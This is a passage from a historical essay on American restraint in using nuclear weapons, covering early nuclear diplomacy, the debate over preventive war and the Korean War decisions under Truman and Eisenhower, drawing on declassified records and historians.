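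American officials also thought they had more time than they did. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects their forecasts of the first Soviet bomb. In 1945 Groves gave estimates of up to 20 years. In September 1948 the CIA put the earliest date at mid-1950 and the most probable at mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. For most of the monopoly, American leaders did not think they were missing their last chance to attack, so their inaction is weaker evidence of restraint than it looks.

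### An offer to end the monopoly

In June 1946 the United States proposed to give up the bomb. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations, and it built on a report that Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, had supervised. An international authority would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic production, from the uranium mine onwards, and would send inspectors everywhere. No country could use its veto to escape punishment for cheating. Once the system worked, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

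Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order, in which all countries would ban and destroy atomic weapons before discussing controls. Each order favoured the side that proposed it. The Soviet Union would have to open its territory and give up its own programme under Baruch's plan while the Americans still had bombs and knew how to make more, whereas Gromyko's plan required the Americans to disarm and trust others to comply before any controls existed. That July, Truman wrote to Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm.

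By May 1948 the UN's atomic commission had given up on international control. NSC 30 blamed the Soviet Union and two governments it controlled, and concluded that the United States should accept no limit on its use of the bomb until a control system existed. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, so he might well have refused any terms. Still, the American plan for international control shows that American leaders would have accepted a world in which nobody had the bomb, provided they could keep their own until the last step.

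### The case for striking first

Some people argued that if the Soviet Union would not agree to controls, the United States should force it to while it still could. Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament, argued this several times between 1945 and 1948. He reasoned that the Soviet Union would soon have the bomb, that two hostile powers armed with it would eventually fight, and that only a world authority could prevent this. Only a country with a monopoly on the bomb could make the other side accept such an authority, so Russell wanted the West to threaten war unless the Soviet Union joined. He expected Stalin to give in, but wrote in 1948 that a war would be worth fighting if he did not. Russell denied this for some years afterwards, but in 1959 he told a BBC interviewer that it was "entirely true" that he had advocated preventive war.

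Compellence is the use of a threat to make an opponent do something. Preventive war goes further. It means starting a war when no attack is imminent, to stop a rival from growing stronger. *Historical Trends on Preemption* attributes to both Winston Churchill and Russell the view that Stalin should have been stopped before he had the bomb, just as Hitler should have been stopped before he rearmed.

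John von Neumann, the mathematician who founded game theory and advised the government on weapons, reportedly said that if people proposed bombing the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today. *Life* magazine published the remark in a tribute after his death in 1957, so the wording may not be exact, but his friends and colleagues knew his views.

Suppose a war now would do damage *D*₁, a later war between two nuclear powers would do damage *D*₂, and the chance of the later war is *p*. Fighting now does less expected harm if *p* is greater than *D*₁/*D*₂. If the later war would be ten times as destructive, *p* only has to be above 10 percent. Von Neumann seems to have thought *p* was close to 1, which now looks badly wrong, but the argument for attacking first can hold with a much lower figure. It also assumes that a war now would remove the danger for good. The Harmon committee's findings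 were the strongest evidence against this assumption, because they suggested that the Soviet government would survive the bombing and control most of Europe afterwards.

Air Force officers had a professional reason to think the same way. They believed that no defence could stop all the bombers, so the only sure protection was to destroy them on the ground. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) traces this idea through lectures, journals and official reports. In 1947 the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini urged the government to revise its notion of aggression and prepare to strike before an enemy could do serious damage. The Joint Chiefs marked these passages of the board's report for the president's attention.

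Gentile counts this as preventive war, but much of it concerns pre-emption, which means striking an enemy who is about to attack. The officers blurred the difference. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, held that an enemy committed an act of war simply by building a force intended to destroy America, a definition that would make almost any Soviet airfield a provocation.

In August 1950, two months into the Korean War, Secretary of the Navy Francis Matthews said in Boston that the United States should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". The State Department disowned the speech, and Truman later sent Matthews to Ireland as ambassador. Within days of the speech, Major General Orvil Anderson, the commandant of the Air War College, recommended preventive war in a newspaper interview, and the Air Force chief of staff, General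 Hoyt Vandenberg, removed him from his post. Truman later wrote that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace".

An official could lose his job for saying in public that the United States should attack, but he could apparently go on thinking it. *Winged Defiance*, a dissertation based partly on transcripts of commanders' conferences and student essays, finds that advocacy of preventive war persisted in the Air Force until 1954.

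### What NSC 68 ruled out, and why

After the Soviet test, Truman ordered a review of American strategy. Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, led the team that wrote the resulting National Security Council paper, *NSC 68*, which reached Truman in April 1950. War was one of the four courses of action it covered.

NSC 68 argued that an atomic attack would do great damage but would not make the Kremlin surrender, and that Soviet forces could still take most or all of Eurasia. A long war would then wreck Western Europe. NSC 68 also warned that a surprise attack would be "repugnant to many Americans" and that responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive". Many people would doubt that the war was just, more of them in Western Europe than in the United States, and the United States would struggle to build a stable order afterwards.

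These objections are partly moral, but most of the passage concerns political damage, such as the predicted outrage among Europeans. The claim about moral corrosion comes closest to saying that the attack would be wrong. The drafters wrote that these less tangible considerations "rule out an attack" unless a Soviet attack was under way or imminent, which kept pre-emption available.

There is some reason to discount the moral tone. *NSC-68*, a chapter in the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*, reports that Nitze hoped the policy paper would be made public, and that its grand language was meant to persuade Congress and voters to support larger military budgets. The paper stayed secret until 1975. But even if Nitze's team wrote the moral passage to win support, they must have expected it to work, and it would have been an odd choice for an audience that saw nothing wrong with a surprise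 attack.

NSC 68 also rejected Russell's ultimatum. In a single clause, without giving a reason, it ruled out using America's "present atomic superiority" as a threat to force agreements on Moscow. In *Making Grand Strategy*, the historian Trachtenberg (1999) warns against reading the paper as purely defensive, since it also called for "calculated and gradual coercion". Nitze and Acheson, who was by then Secretary of State, wanted the United States to become so much stronger than the Soviets that they would retreat without fighting. They objected to coercion in 1950 partly because the United States was not yet strong enough for it.

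*Time* magazine said much the same to a mass readership that year. Its *Background For War* called preventive war in 1950 "military nonsense", whether or not it was also immoral. It said the United States would have a better chance in 1953 if 60 good American and European divisions were defending Western Europe by then.

### The window closes, 1952 to 1954

The next few years are the best test of the military explanation. If the United States held back in 1950 only because it was too weak, it should have become more willing to attack, or at least to issue an ultimatum, as its forces grew. By 1953 it had nearly seven times as many bombs as in 1949, along with the aircraft to deliver them, while Soviet bombers could still barely reach the American mainland. It was clear at the time that this advantage would not last, which is why Trachtenberg titled his earlier study of the period "A 'Wasting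 Asset'".

He argues that the rearmament ordered in late 1950 took two years to transform the military balance, and by then Truman was about to leave office. Acheson never got to use the strength he had asked for. This explains the restraint of Truman's administration but not that of Dwight Eisenhower's, which already had that strength when it took office in January 1953.

Eisenhower did consider attacking first. In September 1953, a month after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device, he wrote to John Foster Dulles, his Secretary of State, about the cost of staying ready indefinitely for a sudden attack. If the cost became unbearable, he wrote, the United States might have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to "initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate". He did not recommend war, but he raised duty as a possible reason to start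 one.

The following spring, a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested considering whether to bring on a war deliberately, before Soviet thermonuclear weapons became a serious threat. General Matthew Ridgway, the Army Chief of Staff, replied in a May 1954 memorandum that the idea was contrary to every principle on which the nation was founded and that most Americans would find it abhorrent. The Strategy Bridge's *The Army Looks to the Future* quotes him writing elsewhere that starting such a war would demonstrate "our complete and utter moral bankruptcy". Years later he was still urging the country to reject preventive nuclear war categorically, according to American Heritage.

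Ridgway had other reasons to dislike the proposal, because the Army stood to lose money and influence under any strategy built around bombers. But he could have protected its budget with a good military case based on targets and divisions, and he chose instead to argue that the proposal was morally wrong.

Eisenhower argued mostly from consequences. In June 1954 he asked a group of senior officers what they would do with a victory that left a starving, ungoverned wasteland from the Elbe to Vladivostok. *U.S. Rejects Proposal For Preventive War* (The Press, New Zealand, 1954) reports that at a press conference in August he said a war that left several cities in ruins could not be called preventive. He added that there were also moral and political reasons against preventive war, but that the idea was so unthinkable in modern conditions that he saw no need to go into them. He probably meant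 that the practical objection was enough, though the remark could also reflect a moral conviction too deep to need defending.

In 1954 the Air Force's last serious proposal, a strategy called Project Control, stalled at the State Department. By December the administration had formally rejected preventive war. Yet a White House (1954) memorandum from that month records Eisenhower insisting that American forces in Europe must keep the freedom to use atomic weapons first once a war had begun.

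### The first-strike study of 1961

For a decade and a half after losing its nuclear monopoly, the United States worked to have far more deliverable weapons than any other country, according to *Rethinking the Bomb*. By the Berlin crisis of 1961, it may have had nuclear primacy, meaning superiority so great that a first strike might destroy the rival's means of retaliation. New satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of missiles able to reach America.

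In September 1961 Carl Kaysen, an economist on John F. Kennedy's White House staff, sent a study of this possibility to General Maxwell Taylor, the president's military adviser. Under the existing war plan, the United States would have launched everything at once and killed about half the Soviet population. Kaysen thought no president would order that in response to a clash over Berlin. He sketched a much smaller surprise attack on 88 aiming points at Soviet bomber bases, the airfields those bombers would stage from, and a few missile sites. American bombers would fly in low and in small numbers to avoid detection. He estimated that fewer than a million Soviet citizens would die, and perhaps only half a million.

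Kaysen thought the attack had a fair chance of substantial success, but he could not rule out that some Soviet bombers, missiles or submarines would survive, and a single one could destroy an American city. Estimates made at the time put American deaths at anywhere from a few million to more than ten million. Western Europe would have fared worse, because the plan left out most of the shorter-range missiles and aircraft that could reach it.

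The journalist Fred Kaplan, in *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), reports that Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's close adviser, was outraged that anyone had worked on such a plan. Later that month, General Thomas Power, who commanded the Strategic Air Command, told Kennedy that the United States should strike first if nuclear war was inevitable. Kennedy asked detailed questions about whether the United States could achieve surprise, and did not order the attack. The Soviet Union's surviving weapons were reason enough not to, because even a president who was almost certain of success would have been risking several cities over access to Berlin.

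The military explanation therefore works well until about 1951, because until then the United States had too few bombs to win a war. Fear of retaliation helps explain the whole period, if it includes fear of what the Soviet army could do to Western Europe before Soviet bombers or missiles could threaten America. Together, these explanations suggest that an attack would have been a bad bet in every year, though less obviously in 1953 than in 1949 or 1961. Political concerns gave the United States some further reason not to attack, mainly because of how allies who would have been occupied or bombed were expected to react.

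This period offers little evidence that a nuclear taboo restrained the United States. Truman and Ridgway voiced real moral objections, but Ridgway objected to starting a war, which would have ruled out an unprovoked attack with conventional bombs as well. Almost everyone who rejected preventive war still planned to use nuclear weapons first if the Soviet army invaded Western Europe.

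## 1950 to 1953: the Korean War under Truman and Eisenhower

In the Korean War the United States fought North Korea and China, neither of which had nuclear weapons. North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950, and within five weeks its army had pushed the American and South Korean defenders into a small area around the port of Pusan. The Americans recovered and advanced deep into the North, but at the end of November a large Chinese attack threatened them with defeat again. In 1951 the front settled near the middle of the peninsula, where it stayed until the armistice of July 1953 because American leaders could not break the stalemate without unacceptable losses or risks.

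According to Dingman's *Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean War* (1988), the United States had nearly 300 atomic bombs in June 1950 and more than 260 aircraft that could deliver them, but all of those aircraft were in the continental United States. On the first evening of the war, Truman asked General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, whether American planes could destroy Soviet bases near Korea. Vandenberg said they could if they used atomic bombs. Truman ordered plans for such an attack in case the Soviet Union joined the fighting, and nobody in the room objected.

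### Why the Joint Chiefs held back

On 9 July, with American troops retreating, General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, suggested making atomic weapons available to General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in the Far East. The Chiefs set the idea aside. Dingman thinks they doubted MacArthur's judgment, put Europe first, and hesitated to use the bomb where it might not be decisive.

The Chiefs' main worry about the size of the stockpile was that a bomb dropped in Korea would not be available for a war in Europe. A stockpile of 300 left less to spare than the number suggests, because the 1949 plan to attack Soviet cities called for 133 bombs even if none were lost on the way. Tannenwald reports in *The Nuclear Taboo* that the Chiefs also saw few useful targets in Korea.

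They also feared a disappointing result. If the United States dropped an atomic bomb on troops scattered through the hills and the troops fought on, Soviet leaders would learn that they had less to fear than they thought. A Pentagon study in July 1950 argued that unused bombs were far more useful as a deterrent than they could be in Korea, where nobody could predict the results. This argument doesn't depend on morality, and it favours restraint whenever commanders are unsure what a bomb will achieve.

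MacArthur was more confident. When Vandenberg visited him in Tokyo in July and asked how he would cut off Chinese forces if they entered the war, MacArthur spoke of "a unique use for the atomic bomb" to seal them off inside North Korea. At the end of the month Truman sent ten B-29s to Guam. They were fitted for atomic bombs, but the nuclear cores stayed in the United States, and the aircraft returned there before Chinese troops began crossing the border.

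In the summer of 1950, State Department planners concluded that the United States should use the bomb in Korea only if the Soviet Union or China entered the war and only if using it promised decisive success. China entered the war in November, but the Joint Chiefs still advised against using the bomb except in the most compelling military circumstances. They now cited world opinion and the risk of a wider war as well as battlefield conditions. Truman had just told a press conference that the bomb was under "active consideration", which prompted the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, to hurry to Washington.

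Some officers thought the Chiefs were wrong. General Kenneth Nichols, who ran the military's atomic weapons organisation, pressed each of them to use the bomb and found them "lukewarm". He wanted to use it against the Chinese partly to show that the United States would use any weapon it had. General James Gavin, who toured Korea with a group of weapons scientists in the autumn of 1950, later wrote that there had been good targets that summer for leaders with "the moral courage" to attack them.

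Dean Rusk, then the State Department's senior official for the Far East, recalled that MacArthur's all-out war would have required the mass destruction of Chinese cities, and that Truman "never spent an instant even thinking about it". Rusk also said that Vandenberg flew over a large dam on the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, and dropped the largest conventional bomb in the American arsenal on it, which left only a small scar. According to Rusk, Vandenberg reported that only a nuclear weapon could destroy the dam, and Truman refused to use one.

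This is the closest the Truman years come to a clean test, because the president had a definite target and a military reason to use the bomb on it. But Rusk told the story decades later, and a strike on the Chinese border could have widened the war. Truman's own recollection combines concern about mass killing with fear of a wider war. He said he could not order "the slaughter of 25,000,000" or a third world war.

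### The bombs go to Guam

In 1948 Truman refused to give the armed forces custody of atomic bombs. In April 1951 he let them hold complete bombs for the first time, authorising the transfer of a small number to Guam without first consulting the Atomic Energy Commission.

Truman was dismissing MacArthur at the same time. In a diary entry for 9 April (Truman Library, 1951), he writes that he went over the recall orders with Bradley and other advisers and approved them. Ross reports Wellerstein's view that an unspoken bargain linked the dismissal to the transfer of the bombs. In this view, Truman needed military support for firing a popular general, and handing over some bombs showed that he trusted the armed forces while making clear that they answered to civilians.

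No document would record an unspoken bargain, so the case for it rests largely on timing. There was also a practical reason to keep bombs on Guam, since bombs stored in the United States would have taken longer to use. Tannenwald reports that General Matthew Ridgway, who replaced MacArthur, received authority that month to make an atomic strike if the Chinese launched a major air attack from outside Korea. Truman could have wanted both a quicker response and the Chiefs' goodwill.

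It is hard to know how much Ridgway could have done without asking, so his authority may not have been as large an exception to presidential control as it sounds. By September 1952 Truman had agreed that the military would hold all the bombs kept abroad, while he alone would decide on their use. *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons* (1952), published in the State Department's official records series, Foreign Relations of the United States, adds that the president wanted advice from a special committee of the National Security Council before any such decision. The standing orders for Korea in early 1953 allowed atomic weapons only if American forces "would otherwise be faced with a military disaster", and only with the president's approval.

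Physical custody of nuclear weapons kept moving towards the military. In May 1953, the acting heads of the State and Defense Departments agreed to recommend transferring all completed weapons to Defense, according to the National Security Council's *Memorandum for the President* (1953).

### The dispute over targets

The Army had a team from Johns Hopkins University study in Korea whether the war offered any targets worth an atomic bomb. In *Tactical Employment of Atomic Weapons*, Rumbaugh, Green and colleagues (1951) reviewed the recent fighting and calculated what a 40-kiloton bomb exploded in the air would have done at particular places and times.

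The team found some very large targets. On the night of 31 December 1950, about 120,000 Chinese and North Korean soldiers were gathered to attack one stretch of the front. Six bombs dropped shortly before midnight would have caused at least 30,000 casualties and, the team judged, turned a Chinese breakthrough into a disaster. Five weeks earlier, a single bomb could have destroyed an entire Chinese army near the town of Taechon as an organised force. On average, the team expected each bomb to kill 2,000 to 3,000 enemy soldiers and seriously wound as many again.

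The team had weeks to piece together reports of where the Chinese had been, but concluded that existing intelligence methods could not have found most concentrations behind the front in time. Even after somebody spotted a target, the bombers had to come from distant airfields, and a large share of the targets would have moved before they arrived. The roads and bridges could not carry the heavy guns that might have fired atomic shells from closer range. The Air Force also lacked suitable equipment for guiding an atomic attack close to friendly troops.

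Ridgway's headquarters sent comments on the study in July 1951. His staff thought intelligence had done better than the team believed, and had detected division-sized groups of reserve troops. They agreed that most of these groups would have dispersed before a bomb arrived. They thought American forces might have attacked many of them decisively if bombs and aircraft had been at airfields near the front. But they expected Chinese soldiers, who were already skilled at hiding in covered shelters by day, to get better at it after the first atomic attack.

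The study also gave some support to the Chiefs' argument that bombs were scarce. Rumbaugh and colleagues advised the Army to plan on ten warheads for each enemy division. At that rate, the entire June 1950 stockpile would have been enough for about 30 divisions, with nothing left to use against the Soviet Union. Ridgway's staff thought ten was excessive.

In September and October 1951, American bombers rehearsed atomic attacks in Korea in an exercise called Hudson Harbor. The exercise confirmed the Johns Hopkins study's prediction that large bodies of troops would be hard to find in time to hit them. Both sides in the dispute over targets could therefore be right, since the troops could be there without anyone being able to hit them.

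Tannenwald suspects that moral reluctance lay behind the difficulty. Truman disliked the bomb and kept it away from the armed forces, so they were slow to plan for its use on a battlefield. Hardly any troops had trained for it, no suitable aircraft or weapons were near the front, and the staffs in Korea had nobody qualified to plan a nuclear attack. Officers who reported a lack of suitable targets would have been telling the truth, but the lack would have been partly the result of a choice Truman had made for other reasons. This would also help to explain why supporters of the bomb tended to see good targets and opponents tended to see none.

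Doubts about the bomb's military usefulness may also have made it easier to condemn on moral grounds. Officers who had heard for months that the bomb would achieve nothing in Korea had no reason to argue with people who called it immoral. The lack of preparation also had causes unrelated to moral objections. The early bombs were so heavy that only the largest aircraft could carry them, and the planners had spent their time planning attacks on Soviet cities because they feared a war with the Soviet Union.

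Ridgway does not fit the pattern. He later wrote that using nuclear weapons for anything short of retaliation or national survival was "the ultimate in immorality", but his staff reported large targets in 1951. Better evidence came in 1953, when bombs were less scarce and Eisenhower, the new president, wanted to use them.

### Eisenhower looks for a target

Dwight Eisenhower took office in January 1953 determined to end the war. The United States by then had more than a thousand nuclear warheads, including tactical ones. By Tannenwald's count, Eisenhower's National Security Council discussed using nuclear weapons in Korea seven times that spring. The Council's deputy executive secretary usually wrote up notes of the meetings within days, and these notes are among the best evidence on any nuclear decision.

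On 11 February 1953 the Council discussed Kaesong, an area of about 28 square miles that the Americans had agreed not to attack during armistice talks. The local commander, General Mark Clark, reported that the Communists had filled it with troops and supplies. According to the *Memorandum of Discussion at the 131st Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953), Eisenhower said Kaesong was a good target for tactical atomic weapons and that the United States could not go on indefinitely as it was. He added that if the allies objected, the United States might ask them for three or more divisions to drive the Communists back instead.

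John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, then raised the "moral problem", by which he meant that the Soviet Union had succeeded in setting atomic weapons apart from all others. He wanted to "break down this false distinction". Bradley thought it unwise to mention atomic weapons to the allies yet, and Eisenhower ruled out discussing weapons or military plans with them.

In late March the Chiefs and State Department officials discussed the military case for using nuclear weapons. The State Department's *Memorandum of the Substance of Discussion* records that General Lawton Collins, the Army chief of staff, was "very skeptical" about using them tactically in Korea. The enemy had dug in along a 150-mile front, and an atomic test the week before had shown that well-entrenched men could survive very close to an explosion. Rumbaugh and colleagues had studied a moment more favourable to nuclear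 use, when the Chinese were massing in the open to attack. They estimated that troops under good cover would suffer about half as many casualties as troops in the open.

Collins also worried about Soviet retaliation. American supplies came through the ports of Pusan and Inchon, which he called ideal atomic targets. The Johns Hopkins team had reached a similar conclusion two years before, when it calculated that five bombs could have destroyed 99 percent of the aircraft based in Korea. Vandenberg preferred to use atomic weapons on the air bases in Manchuria, the part of China that borders Korea. Paul Nitze of the State Department said there was "no unshakeable policy barrier" to atomic use and that the government had to weigh the advantages and disadvantages.

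### The "tabu"

When the Council met with civilian consultants on 31 March, Eisenhower admitted that Korea had few good tactical targets, but thought atomic weapons would be "worth the cost" if they brought a substantial victory and an advance to the narrow waist of the peninsula. Tannenwald says few people in the earlier debate had defended using the bomb while granting that the targets were poor.

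Deane Malott, a consultant, urged Eisenhower to use a couple of atomic bombs despite public "hysteria" about them. The *Memorandum of Discussion at a Special Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) records Eisenhower's reply that perhaps the United States should, but that the effect on its allies would be very serious because they expected the two superpowers to fight any atomic war on allied territory. Eisenhower and Dulles agreed completely that "somehow or other the tabu" around atomic weapons had to go. Dulles admitted that the United States could not use the bomb given world opinion at the time. He said the country was spending vast sums on "weapons we cannot use", in a clause that stayed secret until 1996.

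Although Eisenhower was known for hiding his intentions, his tough talk was probably not a bluff aimed at China. Tannenwald notes that he was speaking in secret to his own advisers. He still might not have given the order, because a president may also push an idea to hear the objections to it.

Two days later, the staff paper *Analysis of Possible Courses of Action in Korea* (1953) set out six options. Courses A to C kept the fighting inside Korea, and D to F extended it to China by air attack and naval blockade. The paper listed arguments for and against using atomic weapons, but did not include the objection that using them would be wrong. They would be quicker and cheaper than conventional weapons, but failure would weaken deterrence, and the worthwhile strategic targets lay outside Korea. Setting a precedent would also be dangerous, because American ports and airfields were better targets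 than anything the enemy had. Allies might fear a general war or withdraw their support.

The same paper shows that US policy since February 1950 had been to use chemical and biological weapons only in retaliation. The government had no such rule for the atomic bomb, whose use the president could approve to prevent a military disaster, so poison gas was closer to being taboo, at least in formal policy.

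### A plan for China

On 6 May Bradley told the Council that the Communists seemed to be trying to bring aircraft back to four airfields in North Korea. Eisenhower asked whether the airfields might be a suitable target for testing the effectiveness of an atomic bomb. According to the *Memorandum of Discussion at the 143d Meeting* (1953), he had become convinced that the United States had to consider the bomb "simply another weapon in our arsenal". Bradley doubted that any of the airfields was a useful target.

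A week later the military gave their reasons. The *Memorandum of Discussion at the 144th Meeting* (1953) records officers telling the Council that there were no good strategic targets within Korea. But they were "most anxious" to use atomic weapons in considerable numbers outside Korea, and thought no attack on China would be effective without them. Eisenhower was not satisfied with the answer about Korea and asked about a bomb that would penetrate the ground before exploding. He was told that tests in Nevada had produced an effect like an earthquake, but that such a bomb might not kill enough troops to justify its use. He still thought atomic weapons might be cheaper, "dollar-wise", than shipping conventional shells across the Pacific to fire at dugouts.

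These exchanges suggest that the Chiefs' technical doubts were sincere and not a cover for moral ones. The president was asking for targets, and the Chiefs no longer had to save every bomb for Europe, but they still advised against atomic attacks on dug-in troops. At the same time, they recommended atomic attacks on China, where many more civilians would have been at risk. Officers with a hidden moral objection to the bomb would have been unlikely to recommend that.

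Walter Bedell Smith, standing in for Dulles, said that if the United States attacked China, allies might pull their troops out of Korea and NATO would probably break up for a time. He also expected the Soviet Union to intervene. But he thought a quick success would bring many of the allies back. Eisenhower was more worried about losing them. He said many Europeans considered a global war worse than surrender to Communism because it would obliterate their civilisation.

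The Chiefs presented their choice on 20 May. In the *Memorandum by the Joint Chiefs of Staff to the Secretary of Defense* they combined the three harshest courses into one surprise offensive by land, sea and air, with "extensive strategical and tactical use of atomic bombs". They warned against starting with a limited attack, which might fail. They listed the risks as a long war with China, war with the Soviet Union, a global war, heavy casualties and the loss of allies. The published minutes leave out Collins's account of the operation, but Tannenwald found it in the Eisenhower Library. Under this plan, American forces would first use mustard gas to drive the Chinese out of their positions, and then drop atomic bombs on them in the open. The first step would have broken the government's own rule on gas.

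Eisenhower said his "one great anxiety" was that Soviet aircraft might attack the almost defenceless cities of Japan. This was a reasonable fear, because Japan lies close to Soviet territory. He returned to the danger of Soviet intervention at the end of the meeting and called it his only real worry. Tannenwald writes that Eisenhower and Dulles seemed far more concerned about the taboo and public opinion than about Soviet retaliation. That description fits the February and March meetings better than this one, at which the Council considered an actual plan of attack.

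The Council's decision was also less final than the word "approved" suggests. According to the *Memorandum of Discussion at the 145th Meeting* (1953), the Council's members agreed that the Chiefs' plan should serve "as a general guide" if the United States had to do more in Korea, and put off further consideration until other studies were ready. The first step on the Chiefs' list was to get the president's authority to use atomic weapons, which he had not given. Eisenhower spoke of May 1954 as the date to be ready to attack, so the Council had a year before it had to decide.

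A few weeks later the Chinese accepted terms, and the two sides signed an armistice on 27 July. Barnes explains in *Ending the Korean War* that historians disagree about whether American atomic threats helped bring this about.

### Trying to make the bomb ordinary

Eisenhower and Dulles kept trying to remove the special status of nuclear weapons after the war. In August 1953 Admiral Arthur Radford, the new chairman of the Joint Chiefs, complained that the United States was spending vast sums on weapons and then holding back from using them because of public opinion. Later that year he described a plan for a massive atomic air strike on the Chinese if they broke the armistice. Eisenhower asked whether the Chiefs had worked out the targets, and Radford said they had not, according to minutes in Foreign Relations of the United States.

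After a conference in Bermuda in December, Dulles told the Council that the British and French had shown "very stubborn resistance" to any automatic use of atomic weapons, even if the Communists restarted the Korean War. His report is published in Foreign Relations of the United States.

The campaign had more success inside the American government. Under its policy of "massive retaliation", the administration planned to use tactical nuclear weapons in local wars as well as a global one, and the stockpile grew more than twentyfold between 1953 and 1962. Yet civilian officials still treated these weapons differently from others. In 1957 the Joint Chiefs wanted permission to send atomic-capable weapons to Korea at once, while the National Security Council's planners proposed that the president decide the timing after consulting the Secretaries of State and Defense. The National Security Archive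 has published the record of that discussion.

In 1958 Eisenhower gave Dulles his own rough estimate that as much as two-thirds of the world and half of American opinion opposed their policy. He was in effect admitting that their campaign had failed to persuade the public. In 1952 Nichols had seen deliberate use of the bomb as a way to keep it from acquiring a special status. By the time Eisenhower and Dulles wanted to break the taboo, using the bomb for that purpose would already have been very politically damaging.

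### Truman, the taboo and the armistice

Wellerstein gives Truman much of the credit for restraint. Lauder quotes Wellerstein's conclusion that Truman brought nuclear decisions under the president's control because he wanted "the power to make sure they were not used again". The Korean War partly supports this. Truman could have given MacArthur the bomb in the worst weeks of the war, but didn't. However, his senior military advisers never recommended using it in Korea, so he did not have to overrule them. Nitze later said he knew of nobody in the executive branch who was pushing to use the bomb. That overlooks Nichols and Gavin, but is probably right about the people closest to the president.

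Presidential control also worked differently under Eisenhower, who in the spring of 1953 was keener than anyone else in the discussions to use atomic weapons inside Korea. His generals raised most of the objections. If the presidential control that Truman set up helped to prevent nuclear use, it did so because of who was president.

Tannenwald argues that an emerging taboo restrained both presidents. Truman felt it himself, whereas Eisenhower and Dulles saw it as an obstacle created by other people. She thinks it prevented a casual resort to the bomb, which gave time for other things to happen. The 1953 minutes are strong evidence that American leaders believed the taboo existed, because they planned to destroy it. The minutes are weaker evidence that the taboo decided the outcome. On 31 March Dulles said that world opinion ruled out using the bomb, yet seven weeks later the Council adopted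 a plan for using a great many bombs.

Nobody knows whether Eisenhower would have carried out that plan, because the armistice of July 1953 came first. The armistice does not show that he had decided against atomic war. In his memoirs he claimed that he had been ready to carry out the plan and that no "world-wide gentleman's agreement" would have stopped him, but his anxiety about Japan and the allies makes that less certain than he made it sound.

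Doubts about the bomb's military usefulness best explain why the United States did not use it inside Korea. Under both Truman, who hated the bomb, and Eisenhower, who wanted to use it, the Joint Chiefs doubted that it would work well there. Fear of retaliation and of the political consequences better explains why the United States did not use it against China, where the Chiefs thought it would work. These two fears overlap, because the allies whose reactions worried Eisenhower were themselves afraid of becoming a battlefield. The best evidence for the taboo explanation is Truman's own revulsion. In the 1953 minutes, the moral objection appears mainly as something that other people felt and that Eisenhower hoped to change.

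## 1950 to 1965: allied objections, Asian opinion and the charge of racism

American officials repeatedly predicted that allies would object to atomic attacks in Asia, and the allies had some leverage. The United States needed their airfields, especially those in Britain and Japan. More than a dozen countries had troops in Korea and could withdraw them. Because the United States was fighting there under United Nations resolutions, it also needed votes at the UN. NATO, founded in 1949, could deter the Soviet Union only if Moscow believed that the alliance's members would stand together.

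But the allies couldn't press their objections too hard, because Western Europe relied on American protection, much of which consisted of the bomb. European governments wanted to keep that protection without being drawn into an atomic war over an Asian country that mattered less to them.

The main study of the Asian side of this problem is *After Hiroshima* (2010), by the historian Matthew Jones. He argues that American leaders believed Asians would see a second use of the bomb as proof of "white superiority", and that this belief affected American strategy.

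### Truman's remark and Attlee's visit

On 30 November 1950, with American troops retreating from the Chinese attack, a reporter asked Truman whether the steps he might take in Korea included the atomic bomb. Truman answered, "That includes every weapon that we have" (Truman Library, 1950). He said there had always been "active consideration of its use", but also that the bomb was a terrible weapon that should not be used on innocent men, women and children. When another reporter asked whether the targets would be military or civilian, Truman said the military would have to decide, and that the commander in the field would have charge of the weapons, "as he always has".

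That commander was MacArthur, whom the British did not trust. Later that day the White House said that only the president could authorise use of the bomb and that he had not done so. It added that if he did, the field commander would have charge of its "tactical delivery", which is unlikely to have reassured the British. Attlee asked to see Truman and arrived in Washington on 4 December, according to The American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement Following Discussions With the Prime Minister of Great Britain* (1950).

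American officials had prepared for Attlee's request with a position paper. It advised Truman to stress that he did not want to use the bomb and hoped to move in step with the British, but to make no commitment that restricted the United States. Truman went further, according to Jessup and Arneson's *Memorandum for the Record*. After a private talk with Attlee on 7 December, he announced that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether to put this in writing. Truman said no, because writing it down would not make a man's word any better.

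The next day Truman left the meeting to settle the public wording with his advisers. Robert Lovett, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, reminded him that the United States had once needed British consent to use the bomb. In a 1943 agreement, recounted in the State Department's *1952 FRUS Staff Study* (1952), each country had promised not to use it against anyone else without the other's approval. Senators who learned of this after the war were so disturbed that the government negotiated an end to the agreement in January 1948.

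Gordon Arneson, the State Department's adviser on atomic matters, then drafted two sentences for the joint communiqué. In them, Truman hoped that world conditions would never call for the bomb and said he wished to keep the prime minister informed of developments that might change the situation, but he no longer promised to consult. According to the University of Toronto's *Truman-Attlee Discussions*, Canada, for which Attlee had also requested consultation, was drawn into the subsequent quarrel over "inform" and "consult".

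The British had written Truman's promise into their minutes, but the Americans wanted it deleted because the president had corrected himself. The British removed it from the copy they gave the Americans and kept it in their own files.

On 12 December Attlee asked the House of Commons to read his statement together with the communiqué (Hansard 1950), and said he was fully satisfied. Many members and newspapers were not satisfied, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Use of Atom Bomb*. *The Times* complained that he had not answered those who wanted the bomb used only with UN authority or after full consultation with friendly powers.

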